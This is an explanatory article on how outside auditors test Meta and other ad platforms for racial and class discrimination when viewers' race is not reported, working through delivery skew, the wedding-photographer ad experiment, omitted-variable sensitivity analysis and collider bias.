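# Auditing ad platforms for discrimination when viewers' race and class are not observed

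## What an outside auditor of an ad platform can and cannot see

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use software to decide which ads each person sees. United States federal law prohibits discrimination in the advertising of housing, jobs and credit, and for more than a decade academics, journalists and civil rights groups have audited the platforms, meaning they have tested them for such discrimination. Most auditors are outsiders who open an ordinary advertiser's account, buy ads, and read the same performance reports as any other advertiser. Those reports divide an ad's viewers by age, gender and place, but almost never by race or class (socioeconomic status, or a person's position by income, education, occupation or wealth). An outside auditor therefore usually can't use the reports alone to compare how a platform treats different racial groups.

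### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser first chooses a target audience, the people who are eligible to see the ad. It can choose them by age, location or interests, or by using a list of customers' email addresses that the platform matches to its accounts. In *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019), Facebook announced, as part of a settlement with civil rights groups, that advertisers of housing, employment and credit could no longer target by age, gender or ZIP code.

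Each time the platform then has a space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Instagram tells users that the winning score combines three things: the advertiser's bid, an estimate of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants (such as click or install an app), and a measure of the ad's quality. The highest bidder can therefore lose. In a simplified version that ignores quality and multiplies the other two, a bid of $10 a click with a 1% chance of a click is worth 10 cents to the platform, so it loses to a $6 bid with a 3% chance, which is worth 18 cents. The estimate draws on people's activity on and off Meta's services, and it becomes more accurate as more people see the ad and respond.

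In this second stage, called ad delivery, the platform chooses which eligible people see the ad. The people who see it can be mostly from one group even when the target audience is balanced. ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* describes a 2019 case in which a company that wanted drivers of either sex ran a job ad with no gender targeting, and 87% of the more than 20,000 people who saw it were men.

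An auditor can't tell from a single ad what the 87% should have been, since men may have been online more that week or cheaper to reach. Auditors therefore compare ads that have the same target audience. In *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues ran three job ads to one audience. Men made up 54% of viewers for a generic ad, 66% for an ad about artificial intelligence jobs and 28% for one about supermarket jobs. The difference of 38 percentage points between the last two is a delivery skew, which is a difference in the share of viewers who belong to a given group between two ads with the same target audience.

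An ad can reach groups unevenly without anyone intending it. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, name three main causes. The platform's predictions of relevance may follow stereotypes. Other advertisers may be bidding heavily for one group, so that an ad on a small budget is shown more to people who cost less to reach. Groups may also differ in how often they click.

### What the advertiser's report contains

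Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns*, a developer guide the company updated in June 2026, lists the data an advertiser can retrieve. An advertiser can see total impressions (how many times the ad appeared), reach (how many accounts saw it), money spent, and engagement (recorded responses such as likes, comments and clicks). Many of these figures can be split by age band, gender, country or region, the 210 areas in which Nielsen measures American television audiences, and technical categories such as device and hour of the day.

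Meta's splits can combine age with gender, but they can't combine either with region. An auditor can learn how many women aged 25 to 34 saw an ad, and how many people in Georgia saw it. To learn how many women of that age saw it in Georgia, she has to run a separate ad in Georgia alone. Meta also describes all the split figures as estimates. It calculates reach in the television areas from a sample, in which places with few viewers may be missing or appear scaled up. This is a problem for auditors who want to use place as a substitute for race.

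The list has no entry for race, ethnicity, income, education, occupation or political leaning. It also gives only totals, with no record of any individual viewer. This makes the missing information harder to fill in, because an auditor has no names to look up in other records that state people's race.

Other platforms leave different gaps. Google labels viewers as male, female or unknown, partly by inferring gender from what they browse, and does not publish how accurate its labels are. Corpus and Koenecke point out that people without a label tend to have left little data online, which is associated with low socioeconomic status, so an audit that drops "unknown" viewers may be dropping poorer ones. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) used only the statistics available to a regular advertiser. Those statistics included gender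 on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, where the team had to use location instead.

### Two questions, and what race does in each

A *treatment effect* is the change in an outcome caused by changing one thing. If the same thousand people would give an ad 30 likes with one photograph and 24 with another, switching to the second photograph has an effect of minus six likes per thousand people. A *confounder* is something related to both the thing changed and the outcome, so its influence can be mistaken for a treatment effect. For example, if the first photograph runs on a Saturday and the second on a Tuesday, and people give more likes at weekends, the day of the week accounts for some of the difference in likes.

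A *proxy* is a variable that stands in for an unobserved trait. Until August 2020, Facebook sold advertisers access to a category labelled "African American (US)", which it inferred from behaviour on the site. Critics treated the category as a stand-in for race, while Facebook insisted that it measured cultural affinity. It was a poor proxy for race. In *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang compared the category in January 2020 with North Carolina's voter register, where people state their own race. The category included 43% of the Black voters on Facebook and 39% of the white voters. Because the state has many more white voters, it included about 150,000 Black people and 428,000 white people.

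Audits of race and advertising tend to ask one of two questions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first question is whether viewers respond differently to an ad because of who is pictured in it. An auditor might run two versions of an ad that differ only in the skin tone of the person shown, and compare the likes. She wants to estimate a treatment effect, and the platform's report gives her likes and impressions for each version, so she can calculate the difference in like rates. But the platform may have shown the two versions to different people, a problem known as divergent delivery. If the audiences differ in race, and Black and white viewers like ads at different rates, some of the gap reflects the difference in audience. Race is a missing *control* here, a trait she would hold constant if she could see it.

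The second question is about the platform: does it show an ad less to Black users than to white ones? Now race defines the groups. Write *N* for the number of eligible users in a group and *n* for the number who saw the ad. The quantity the auditor wants is

*n*(Black) / *N*(Black) − *n*(white) / *N*(white)

and the report contains only the sum of the two *n*'s, along with everyone else who saw the ad. Take an ad for which 100,000 Black and 100,000 white users are eligible, and which reaches 20,000 of them. If 10,000 of those reached are Black, the difference is zero. If 4,000 are Black, it is 4% minus 16%, or minus 12 percentage points. The report reads 20,000 in both cases, and its age and gender columns could be identical too. Race is the missing *grouping variable*, and without it, or something in its place, there is no estimate to argue about.

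An auditor can therefore estimate an answer to the first question, though it may be wrong, but cannot estimate one to the second. A bad proxy leaves part of the change in audience uncorrected when it is used as a control, and it makes the comparison less accurate when it is used to form the groups, because it puts some people in the wrong one. The two questions are connected because the platform uses viewers' responses to predict who should see an ad. If people click less on ads that picture Black faces, the platform has a commercial reason to show those ads to somebody else.

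### An audit from the public archive

An auditor can audit a platform without buying any ads. *Auditing Digital Platforms for Discrimination in Economic Opportunity Advertising* (Kingsley et al., 2020) examines 141,063 ads collected between October 2019 and May 2020 from the Ad Library, Facebook's public archive of ads. The researchers used machine-learning classifiers to sort the ads into housing, employment, credit, political or other, then calculated how the viewers in each category divided by age group and gender.

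Men made up 57.9% of the audience for credit ads, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's discriminatory ad targeting illustrates the dangers of biased algorithms*, although more women than men use Facebook in the United States. Ads for jobs and housing skewed towards women. People aged 25 to 34 saw more of the housing ads than any other age group.

The advantage of this kind of study is that it uses ads bought by real advertisers, in greater numbers than any academic budget could pay for. But it is purely observational, meaning that the researchers only recorded what happened, and that limits the conclusions the figures can support. One problem is the sample. The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020) explained that the job, housing and credit ads came from an archive meant for political advertising, and that some were there by mistake. Nobody knows how closely misfiled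 job ads resemble job ads in general.

It is harder for an outside auditor to tell whether the advertiser or the platform caused a skewed audience. The Markup had found a Wisconsin care agency that chose not to show its job ad to anyone over 54. The ad library would show no older viewers for an ad like that, but it would also show none if the advertiser had included all ages and the delivery system had not shown the ad to older people. As Zang noted in 2021, the library did not disclose which targeting options an advertiser had used, so an auditor could not distinguish the two cases. Kingsley's figures are good evidence that men and women saw different economic opportunities, but weak evidence about whether Facebook or its advertisers were responsible.

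The study could establish nothing about race because the archive had no field for it, and it still has none. According to Meta's current documentation, the archive gives the age, gender and region of an ad's viewers and, outside Europe, only for political and issue ads. NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, an assessment by a research laboratory in Rio de Janeiro, describes the library in the European Union and the United Kingdom as covering every type of ad from the past year, and Meta's *Age Country Gender Reach Breakdown* provides figures for each EU country. An auditor in Europe could therefore study job ads directly instead of relying on stray ones, but still by age and gender rather than race.

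### What the platform's models can recover

Facebook does not ask its users for their race, which might suggest that it knows as little about their race as an outside auditor does, and that its systems could hardly treat racial groups differently. In late 2019, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested a similar idea, using a change that the settlement had required in one of Facebook's tools.

With Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool, an advertiser uploads a list of people, the source list, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. The resulting audience is at least 1% of a country's population, or about 2.3 million people in the United States. For housing, job and credit ads, the settlement required a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, which did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests or ZIP code. Both versions were available at the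 same time, so the researchers could give each the same source list and compare the results.

To measure gender, the auditors only had to run ads and read the platform's reports. When the source list was all women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool were women, compared with 91.2% for the version that could not use gender.

Facebook gave no breakdown by race, so the researchers worked from audience sizes. Using voters of known race from the North Carolina register, they uploaded a source list of 10,000 Black voters and two reference lists, one of 900,000 other Black voters and one of 900,000 white voters. Facebook's planning tool estimates roughly how many people an ad could reach in a day and lets advertisers exclude a list. In the paper's worked example, the white reference list had a reach of 81,000. A Lookalike audience had a reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000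 when the researchers excluded the white reference list. The 37,000 people removed must have been in both the Lookalike audience and the white reference list, so the Lookalike audience contained about 46% of the reachable white voters on that list. The researchers repeated these steps with the Black reference list to get a comparison figure.

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
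|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The racial pattern remained after Facebook removed the demographic inputs. With the ordinary tool, a Black voter on the reference lists was 3.8 times as likely as a white one to land in the audience built from Black voters, and with the modified tool, 5.1 times as likely. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that the pattern persisted because thousands of innocuous details about a person, taken together, carry much the same information as the deleted fields. They did not accuse Facebook of building the tool badly.

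Zang repeated the exercise in January 2020 and January 2021, with samples that were half Black and half white. Of the sampled voters who fell into a Special Ad audience built from Black voters, 83% were Black in 2020 and 76% in 2021. The result did not hold for every group. Audiences built from Asian voters were 44% Asian in 2020 but only 36% in 2021, against a baseline of 33%.

These tests cover less than a reader might infer from their headline numbers. They include only voters in one state whose race was on file, though most members of each audience lived elsewhere, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call their racial results suggestive. The tests also examine only how the tools, as they stood between 2019 and 2021, built a target audience, which happens before any auction. They establish that Facebook's models could separate Black from white users well enough to reproduce the racial make-up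 of a list without anyone supplying users' race, but they do not show that Facebook kept a hidden field marked "race".

Platforms still know more than outside auditors do. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Meta staff, reports that Meta ranks ads partly using a 72-number summary of each user, based on data such as the pages they have liked and the ads they have clicked. An advertiser who runs a test on Meta can compare its audiences by age and gender. For housing, job and credit ads, Meta now also uses a Variance Reduction System, which, as Corpus and Koenecke describe it, adjusts delivery by age, gender and race to bring an ad's viewers closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Adjusting by race requires some estimate of race, which Meta does not include in its reports to advertisers.

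## The bias left by a trait nobody measured

Whether an unmeasured trait ruins an audit depends on how strongly the trait affects the result and how unevenly viewers with that trait are spread across the ads. Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, tested whether Instagram ads for wedding photographers get fewer likes when the people pictured have darker skin, and found a clear penalty. They also found that Meta had shown the pictures to very different audiences, but they could measure those differences only by age and gender.

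### The wedding-photographer ads

It is hard to change only the skin tone in a photograph, because lighting, shadow and contrast change with it, and viewers may be reacting to those. Sehgal and Svirsky therefore used four pictures in each comparison. Two were similar wedding photographs, one with light skin and one with dark. The other two were the same photographs cropped, so that the dress and flowers took up less of the frame and skin took up more. Any difference between the two photographs that has nothing to do with skin should already appear in the uncropped pair, where the researchers can subtract it. They measured whether cropping helped the light picture more than the dark one:

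(light cropped − light uncropped) − (dark cropped − dark uncropped)

Each term is a like rate, meaning likes divided by viewers. Statisticians call a comparison of this form a difference-in-differences.

The researchers repeated this with six sets of pictures. In two sets, different models held the same pose. In the other four, the researchers used Photoshop to darken the skin in two original photographs and lighten it in two others. The resulting 24 ads had the same account name and, within each set, the same caption. All targeted the same 9.6 million adult Instagram users in the United States interested in wedding photography. Each ad had a budget of $18.39 for 24 hours, and the researchers asked Meta to aim for engagement. They had pre-registered the main comparison, putting it on public record before running the ads.

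The ads reached 34,419 people, who gave 7,530 likes.

| Picture | Viewers | Like rate | Women among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin, uncropped | 10,449 | 18.4% | 84.4% |
| Light skin, cropped | 6,335 | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| Dark skin, uncropped | 10,446 | 18.3% | 80.3% |
| Dark skin, cropped | 7,189 | 24.1% | 52.5% |

The uncropped pictures did equally well for both skin tones. Cropping raised the like rate by 12.4 percentage points for light skin and 5.8 for dark skin, so the raw penalty for dark skin is 6.6 points. The published estimate is 6.4 points, from a regression (a statistical model of how likes vary with features of the picture and the viewer) that leaves out the 260 viewers whose gender Meta did not know. The estimate falls to 5.6 points with controls for viewers' age and gender.

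The penalty is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the six sets as six small experiments, it appears in all of them, ranging from 4.2 to 12.4 points. This is a better check than the paper's own margins of error, which are a poor guide because they group the data into only four clusters, one for each type of picture, and that is too few for the usual calculation.

The estimated cost to advertisers is less certain. Across all the pictures, the like rate was 23.1% for light skin and 20.7% for dark, from which Sehgal and Svirsky calculate that an advertiser picturing darker skin must spend 11.59% more for the same number of likes. Their abstract gives this as $1,159 for every $1,000, but an 11.59% increase is about $1,116. They also assume that a viewer costs the same whichever picture the ad uses, but the equal budgets bought 17,635 viewers for dark skin and 16,784 for light. If every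 ad spent its full budget, a like on a dark-skinned picture cost about 6% more.

In a further test, which they had not pre-registered, the researchers let Meta divide a shared budget among the four pictures in each set. Meta spent 64% of the money on pictures with light skin, though in one of the six sets about three quarters went to those with dark skin.

Sehgal and Svirsky also ran the 24 ads in Brazil, where they found a smaller penalty of 1.3 points across 131,219 views, or 1.5 points with controls. The penalty was reversed in two of the six sets, by almost 13 points in one of them, so the Brazilian result is weaker evidence that the finding is robust than they take it to be.

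The largest effect in the American data is on the audience. Cropping the light-skinned pictures cut the share of women among viewers from 84% to 39%, and the share aged 18 to 24 from 62% to 33%. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) had already reported such shifts after changes to an ad's headline, text or image. If cropping a photograph can change the gender and age of an audience this much, it may also change its race, class or politics.

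### Impact times imbalance

*Omitted-variable bias* is the error in an estimated effect caused by leaving out a confounder. Its formula is easiest to derive for an audience of two groups.

Suppose that one group likes wedding ads more than the other does, by the same gap *g* whatever the picture. Let *a* be the less keen group's like rate for ad A, and let *p*(A) and *p*(B) be the keener group's share of the viewers of each ad. Changing picture A to picture B changes everyone's like rate by τ, the treatment effect. Then

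like rate of A = *a* + *g* × *p*(A)

like rate of B = *a* + τ + *g* × *p*(B)

and subtracting the first from the second gives

observed difference = τ + *g* × [*p*(B) − *p*(A)]

The last term, the bias, is the trait's effect on liking multiplied by its imbalance across the ads. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call these two parts the trait's "impact" and its "imbalance". Suppose the picture in an ad has no effect on anybody, and the keener group likes 30% of the ads it sees while the other group likes 10%. The impact is then 20 points. If the keener group makes up 60% of one ad's viewers and 40% of the other's, the like rates are 22% and 18%, and the four-point difference is entirely bias.

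The same formula applies to the four-picture design, where the imbalance is the difference-in-differences of the group's shares. Only imbalance that cropping adds can therefore bias the result. If the share of Black viewers were 10 percentage points higher for the dark pictures than for the light ones, both before and after cropping, the two differences would cancel.

Gender can illustrate the formula because Meta reports it. The imbalance in women's share is (39.2 − 84.4) − (52.5 − 80.3), or −17.4 points. According to the regression table, women's like rate was 3.2 points lower than men's, although the paper's text describes the relationship as positive. Multiplying −3.2 by −0.174 gives a bias of about 0.6 of a point, most of the 0.8-point drop in the estimate when the researchers added their controls.

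### How large a gap would explain the penalty?

Nobody can do the same for ethnicity, since neither the impact nor the imbalance is known. But an auditor can assume one and work out the other. Suppose that an ethnic group's share of the audience moved by 17.4 points in the same difference-in-differences, as much as women's did. For the whole 6.4-point penalty to be bias, the gap in like rates between that group and everyone else would have to be

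6.4 ÷ 0.174 ≈ 37 percentage points

That would mean the groups' like rates were, for example, 45% and 8%, in an experiment where the average was 22% and the gap between men and women was about 3 points. Ethnic groups seem unlikely to differ that much in how much they like wedding photographs in general. A gap of 10 points is easier to believe and would account for 1.7 points of the penalty.

The assumed imbalance also needs checking. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) ran Facebook ads with stock photographs to a target audience that was half Black. Photographs of Black people reached audiences that were 73.8% Black on average, compared with 56.3% for photographs of white people. The difference of 17.5 points happens to be almost the same as the gender figure. With computer-generated adult faces, which let the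 researchers vary race and hold the rest of the picture constant, the shares were 81% and 50%.

The Black share of viewers can swing more when the target audience is half Black than when it is national. If a picture of a white person reached a national audience that was 12% Black, a picture of a Black person would reach one that was 23% Black, assuming it raised the odds of a viewer being Black by the same factor as it did with the stock photographs. With the factor from the generated faces, the figure would be 37%. Those shifts of 11 and 25 points would require gaps in like rates of about 58 and 26 points. The shifts also come from comparing one picture with another, whereas in the wedding experiment only the extra shift produced by cropping counts.

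The break-even figure assumes that cropping tilted the light-skinned ads towards people who like more ads, which would inflate the penalty. If cropping tilted them towards people who like fewer, the true penalty is larger than 6.4 points. The figure also assumes that a single trait causes the bias, but ethnicity, class and politics could each contribute a few points or partly cancel one another out.

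The assumption most likely to fail is that the gap between groups is the same for every picture, meaning there is no *interaction* between viewer and picture. Suppose one group's like rate is about 14 points higher than everyone else's for light-skinned pictures and the same as everyone else's for dark-skinned ones, whether or not the pictures are cropped. Suppose too that cropping raises this group's share of the audience as much as it raised the share of viewers who were not women, by 45 points for light skin and 28 for dark. The like rate for light skin then rises by about 14 × 0.45, or roughly 6.4 points, only because the audience has changed, while the rate for dark skin stays the same. The experiment would show the full penalty even though cropping did not change the gap between light and dark skin within any group.

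With an interaction, a gap of 14 points can produce the same penalty that otherwise requires a gap of 37. The regression makes this explanation unlikely for gender, because men's and women's responses to darker skin differed by only 0.1 of a point. There is no such check for ethnicity, where one would most expect an interaction, since white and Black viewers may well respond differently to a white couple and a Black one. Cropping would probably not move an ethnic group's share by 45 points. If it moved the share by 20, the gap would have to be 32. Ethnicity alone could therefore hardly explain the whole penalty, but it could easily explain a good part of it.

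An interaction can also make a penalty look smaller. Suppose white viewers like a light-skinned picture at a rate of 30% and a dark-skinned one at 20%, while Black viewers like them at 20% and 30%. If both pictures go to an audience that is 80% white, the overall rates are 28% and 22%. If Meta instead shows the dark-skinned picture to an audience that is half white, its rate rises to 25%, and the measured penalty falls from 6 percentage points to 3.

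### "The effect survives the controls"

It is tempting to read the fall from 6.4 to 5.6 as evidence that the audience did not cause the penalty. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Controlling for age and gender removes the part of the penalty that comes from differences in age and gender.
2. The penalty hardly changes when the controls go in.
3. Audiences that match on age and gender also match on anything else that affects liking.
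4. So the penalty comes from how viewers respond, and not from who saw the ads.

The regression only partly does what the first step requires. It treats age as a scale from 1 to 6 on which every step has the same effect. It allows men and women to respond differently to darker skin but not to cropping, even though cropping changed the audience most. If men like close-ups more than women do, for instance, the model cannot account for that. The picture itself also influenced the age and gender of its viewers, which is a further complication.

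The estimate fell by an eighth. Sehgal and Svirsky say that the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant, but such a difference may still be real. The fall is about what the formula predicts from gender and age, so there is little reason to attribute it to noise.

The argument depends on the third step, which is weak. Men and women each make up about half of most ethnic groups, so matching two audiences on gender does almost nothing to match them on ethnicity. Sehgal and Svirsky acknowledge that they do not observe many traits, "especially ethnicity, but also traits such as socioeconomic status and political attitudes".

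Economists often treat an estimate that stays stable when controls are added as a sign that little bias remains. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, explains that stability is informative only if the observed traits are a guide to the unobserved ones. The controls must also help explain the outcome, because a control that barely predicts it will hardly change the estimate, however large the bias. Here, adding age and gender raised the share of variation in likes that the regression explained from 1.3% to only 1.7%. These traits are poor predictors of who likes a wedding photograph, so the stable estimate is weak evidence that little bias remains.

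In the body of their paper, Sehgal and Svirsky conclude that the penalty comes either from viewers alone or from viewers combined with decisions by Meta that the researchers could not observe. They call the evidence provisional and do not go as far as the fourth step. In the abstract, they are less careful and write that Meta's budget tool "reinforces these viewer biases".

### The run in which optimisation may have been off

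The researchers also had an accidental second check. To see how the penalty varied across the country, they ran the 24 ads separately in each of the 50 states, 1,200 ads in all. Meta warned them that its audience optimisation would not work properly with so many ads at once, and recommended no more than 250 for an account of their size. If Meta was no longer choosing an audience to suit each picture, the bias from the audience should have disappeared, and any remaining penalty should have come from viewers.

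A penalty remained, as cropping raised the like rate for light skin from 12.6% to 14.1% while the rate for dark skin went from 11.5% to 11.4%. Sehgal and Svirsky report that the main effect persists, with light-skinned pictures "improving by 12%". This is a relative increase, equal to 1.4 percentage points, whereas the main experiment's gain was 12 points. Calculated as before, the penalty is 1.6 points, compared with 6.6 in the raw counts of the main run.

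With 43,385 viewers, the estimate of 1.6 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points if we treat viewers as independent. So there was probably a penalty in this run, and it was almost certainly smaller than the first one.

Taken at face value, the check suggests that viewers alone were not responsible. If optimisation was off, about three quarters of the original penalty disappeared with it. Part of the fall may only reflect a lower starting like rate. When optimisation works, Meta finds people who like a lot of things, and among them the same relative penalty is a larger drop in percentage points. But the penalty also shrank by nearly half in relative terms. In the main experiment, cropping multiplied the like rate by 1.67 for light skin and by 1.32, or 21% less, for dark skin. In the 50-state run the factors were 1.11 and 0.98, a difference of 12%.

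Optimisation was probably still on, though. Sehgal and Svirsky note that they know little about what Meta does after sending this warning, and that other optimisation tools may have kept running. The number of people reached suggests that some did. Every picture had the same budget, yet the light-skinned pictures reached 12,675 people uncropped and only 7,783 cropped, while the dark-skinned ones reached about 11,450 in each version. If delivery had not depended on the picture, all four should have reached similar numbers. The viewers' age and gender would have helped settle this, but the paper does not report them for this run.

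The audience also differed for a reason unrelated to optimisation. Each state had an equal budget, so Wyoming counted for as much as California. Attributing the whole change in the penalty to the warning is therefore risky. The results for individual states do not help to identify prejudice among viewers either. They correlate only weakly with seven other measures of racial attitudes, but a typical state had about 870 viewers, so chance alone would produce differences of several points.

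### Sensitivity analysis

The 37-point calculation is a simple *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a result. Formal versions don't need a particular trait or unit of measurement. Cinelli and Hazlett express the missing trait's impact as the share it would explain of the variation in the outcome that remains after accounting for the measured variables. They express its imbalance as the corresponding share for the treatment. Their *robustness value* is how large both shares would have to be, if they were equal, to reduce the estimate to zero.

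An outsider can work it out from a published regression table. First divide the estimate by its standard error (a measure of its statistical uncertainty), then divide the result by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which in a large sample is almost the number of observations. Calling this *f*, the robustness value is

½ × [√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²]

For the wedding ads, the estimate is 0.064 with a standard error of 0.009, based on about 34,000 viewers. That makes *f* about 0.038 and the robustness value about 3.8%. For a trait that splits the viewers in half, this corresponds to a gap in like rates of about 16 points together with an imbalance of about 40 points, which multiply to 6.4 points, the size of the estimate. The robustness value falls to about 3% after controlling for age and gender.

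To judge whether a robustness value such as 3.8% is large, Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the missing trait with one that the researcher has measured. They set no general threshold. Their example is a study in Darfur, Sudan, of how being injured in an attack on one's village affected attitudes towards peace. The study's result had a robustness value of 13.9%. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence but could otherwise hardly pick out individuals within a village, so a researcher can argue that no unmeasured trait is likely to have mattered more than gender. A trait as strong as gender would explain only 12% of the variation in attitudes and 1% of the variation in injury, which is not enough to remove the result.

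An ad auditor has no comparable argument. She can correctly say that ethnicity would need to predict likes far better than age and gender do to overturn her result, but age and gender hardly predict likes at all. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against using their method this way, because a weak comparison makes any result look robust. There is no reason to assume that ethnicity affects a viewer's response to a close-up of a Black bride less than gender does. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, lists judging whether an influence strong enough to change the result is plausible among the hardest parts of such an analysis.

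Oster's method instead uses how much the estimate moved when measured traits were added, and its result is more worrying. In simplified form, it assumes that unmeasured traits would shift the estimate by the same amount per point of explained variation. Adding age and gender reduced the penalty by 0.8 points and raised the explained variation in likes by 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, explaining another 2.8 percentage points would remove the remaining 5.6 points. The penalty would therefore vanish if all the relevant variables together explained about 4.5% of the variation in likes, which is a low threshold.

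That number also deserves little weight. The published figures for explained variation are rounded to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, which is enough to change the answer noticeably. More seriously, the method assumes a relation between measured and unmeasured traits that the auditor does not know. Cinelli and Hazlett object that Oster's measure of that relation mixes a trait's link to the treatment with its link to the outcome, so researchers easily misjudge what they are assuming. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) cautions that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the controls are correlated with the missing trait, as age may be with ethnicity or class.

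Finally, the treatment in these experiments is the ad's picture, which is the same for everyone who sees the ad. A missing trait can therefore distort the comparison only through the average make-up of each ad's audience. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, shows that in such cases a robustness value calculated from individuals can make a result look more fragile than it is. His reanalysis of a study of how a county's exposure to rising seas affects its residents' views on climate policy raised the value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

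The correction would be much larger for the wedding ads. Only about 1% of the unexplained variation in likes is between the 24 ads, and the rest is between people who saw the same ad. Measured against that 1%, the robustness value rises from 3.8% to about a third. But Strezhnev's method assumes that the treatment does not change who belongs to each group. That is reasonable for a county and its residents, but not for an Instagram ad whose audience went from 84% women to 39% when the researchers cropped the picture.

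## Why adding viewer traits as controls may not isolate the effect

If Meta added a race column to its reports, Sehgal and Svirsky could compare how Black viewers responded to each wedding photograph, do the same for white viewers, and average the two results. That would remove the bias only if, within each race, the people who saw one photograph were otherwise similar to the people who saw the other. The way Meta delivers ads gives little reason to expect this.

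### What an A/B test randomises

An A/B test compares two versions of an ad. According to Meta's *Split Testing* (2026), a guide for developers, the tool divides users into non-overlapping groups, each eligible for only one version. The division is random, but it determines only who *could* see each ad. Within each group, Meta runs its usual auctions, which favour the people it expects to respond to that group's ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, were the first to document the resulting divergent delivery during an A/B test.

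In 2018 researchers helped the City of Detroit test 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, 12 for city jobs and two for local charities, all aimed at users aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. The ads reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of viewers for ads about a domestic violence unit, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% for ads about patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. The gap was larger between the two charity ads, where women made up 57.0% of viewers for one showing children in a classroom and 50.8% for one showing male sports coaches.

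The Detroit test also had a holdout, a random set of people whom Meta had picked for an ad but who did not get it. A holdout lets an advertiser measure an ad's *lift*, the extra responses it causes among the people picked for it. But a holdout doesn't make two ads comparable, because each ad's lift is measured on a different mix of people.

The racial make-up of an audience can shift in the same way. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) cites a test by Kaplan and colleagues in which the audience for a lumber-industry job ad was 55% Black when the ad pictured a Black man and 28% Black when it pictured a white man. Racial make-up is therefore a *post-treatment variable*, meaning one that the treatment, here the picture, changes.

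### Controlling for race when race is not the only difference

Textbooks warn against adjusting for post-treatment variables, and *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls it "almost always a bad idea". In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn that researchers often do it without noticing.

An ad's photograph changes who sees the ad, even though it cannot change any viewer's race. Because the platform's report covers only people who saw an ad, any comparison of likes is already restricted to them, whether or not the report has a race column.

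Suppose people planning a wedding like more wedding photographs, and Meta can infer their plans from their activity but the auditor can't. Each arrow in the diagram runs from a cause to an effect.

```
picture ───→ shown the ad ←─── wedding plans
   │               ↑                 │
   │             race                │
   │               ↓                 │
   └───────────→ like ←──────────────┘
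```

"Shown the ad" is a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) explains that looking only at cases with the same value of a collider can create an association between its causes. Because Meta split the eligible users at random, the picture and wedding plans are unrelated among all of those users, but they can be related among viewers. If Meta expects a picture to appeal mainly to Black users, a white user who sees it was probably picked for some other reason, such as an upcoming wedding.

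Suppose neither the picture nor race affects whether people like an ad. People planning a wedding like 30% of the ads they see, and everyone else likes 10%. The target audience is half Black and half white. Among the users Meta shows picture A, a similar share of Black and white users are planning a wedding. Meta shows picture B to many Black users regardless of their plans, but to few white users who are not planning a wedding.

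| Viewers | Saw picture A | Of whom planning | Like rate | Saw picture B | Of whom planning | Like rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 250 | 20% | 200 | 180 | 28% |
| Black | 500 | 250 | 20% | 800 | 320 | 18% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 20% | 1,000 | 500 | 20% |

Without a race column, the auditor sees 20% for both pictures and correctly concludes that the picture made no difference. When she controls for race, white viewers seem to like picture B more by 8 points and Black viewers seem to like it less by 2. If she weights the groups equally to match the target audience, picture B appears to be 3 points better. Controlling for race has produced a false effect of the picture and a false difference in taste between the groups.

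The example is contrived so that the raw comparison is correct. In a real test, the raw comparison would usually be wrong too. Adding race as a control might make the error smaller or larger, and an auditor can't tell which from the report.

The same problem arises in other studies of discrimination. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. This comparison is fair because the researchers assigned the names. They also compared the friendliness of the replies, but only officials who replied could be included. If the least friendly officials answered emails with white names and ignored those with Latino names, this second comparison would make officials look friendlier to Latino senders than they were. Knox, Lowe and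 Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that police records give biased estimates of discrimination if officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, because the records omit people whom officers saw and left alone.

### When controlling for race would work

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that comparing people at the same value of a post-treatment variable generally has a causal meaning only if the treatment does not change that variable. For ads, this would mean that the picture did not affect delivery, in which case the auditor would not need the control.

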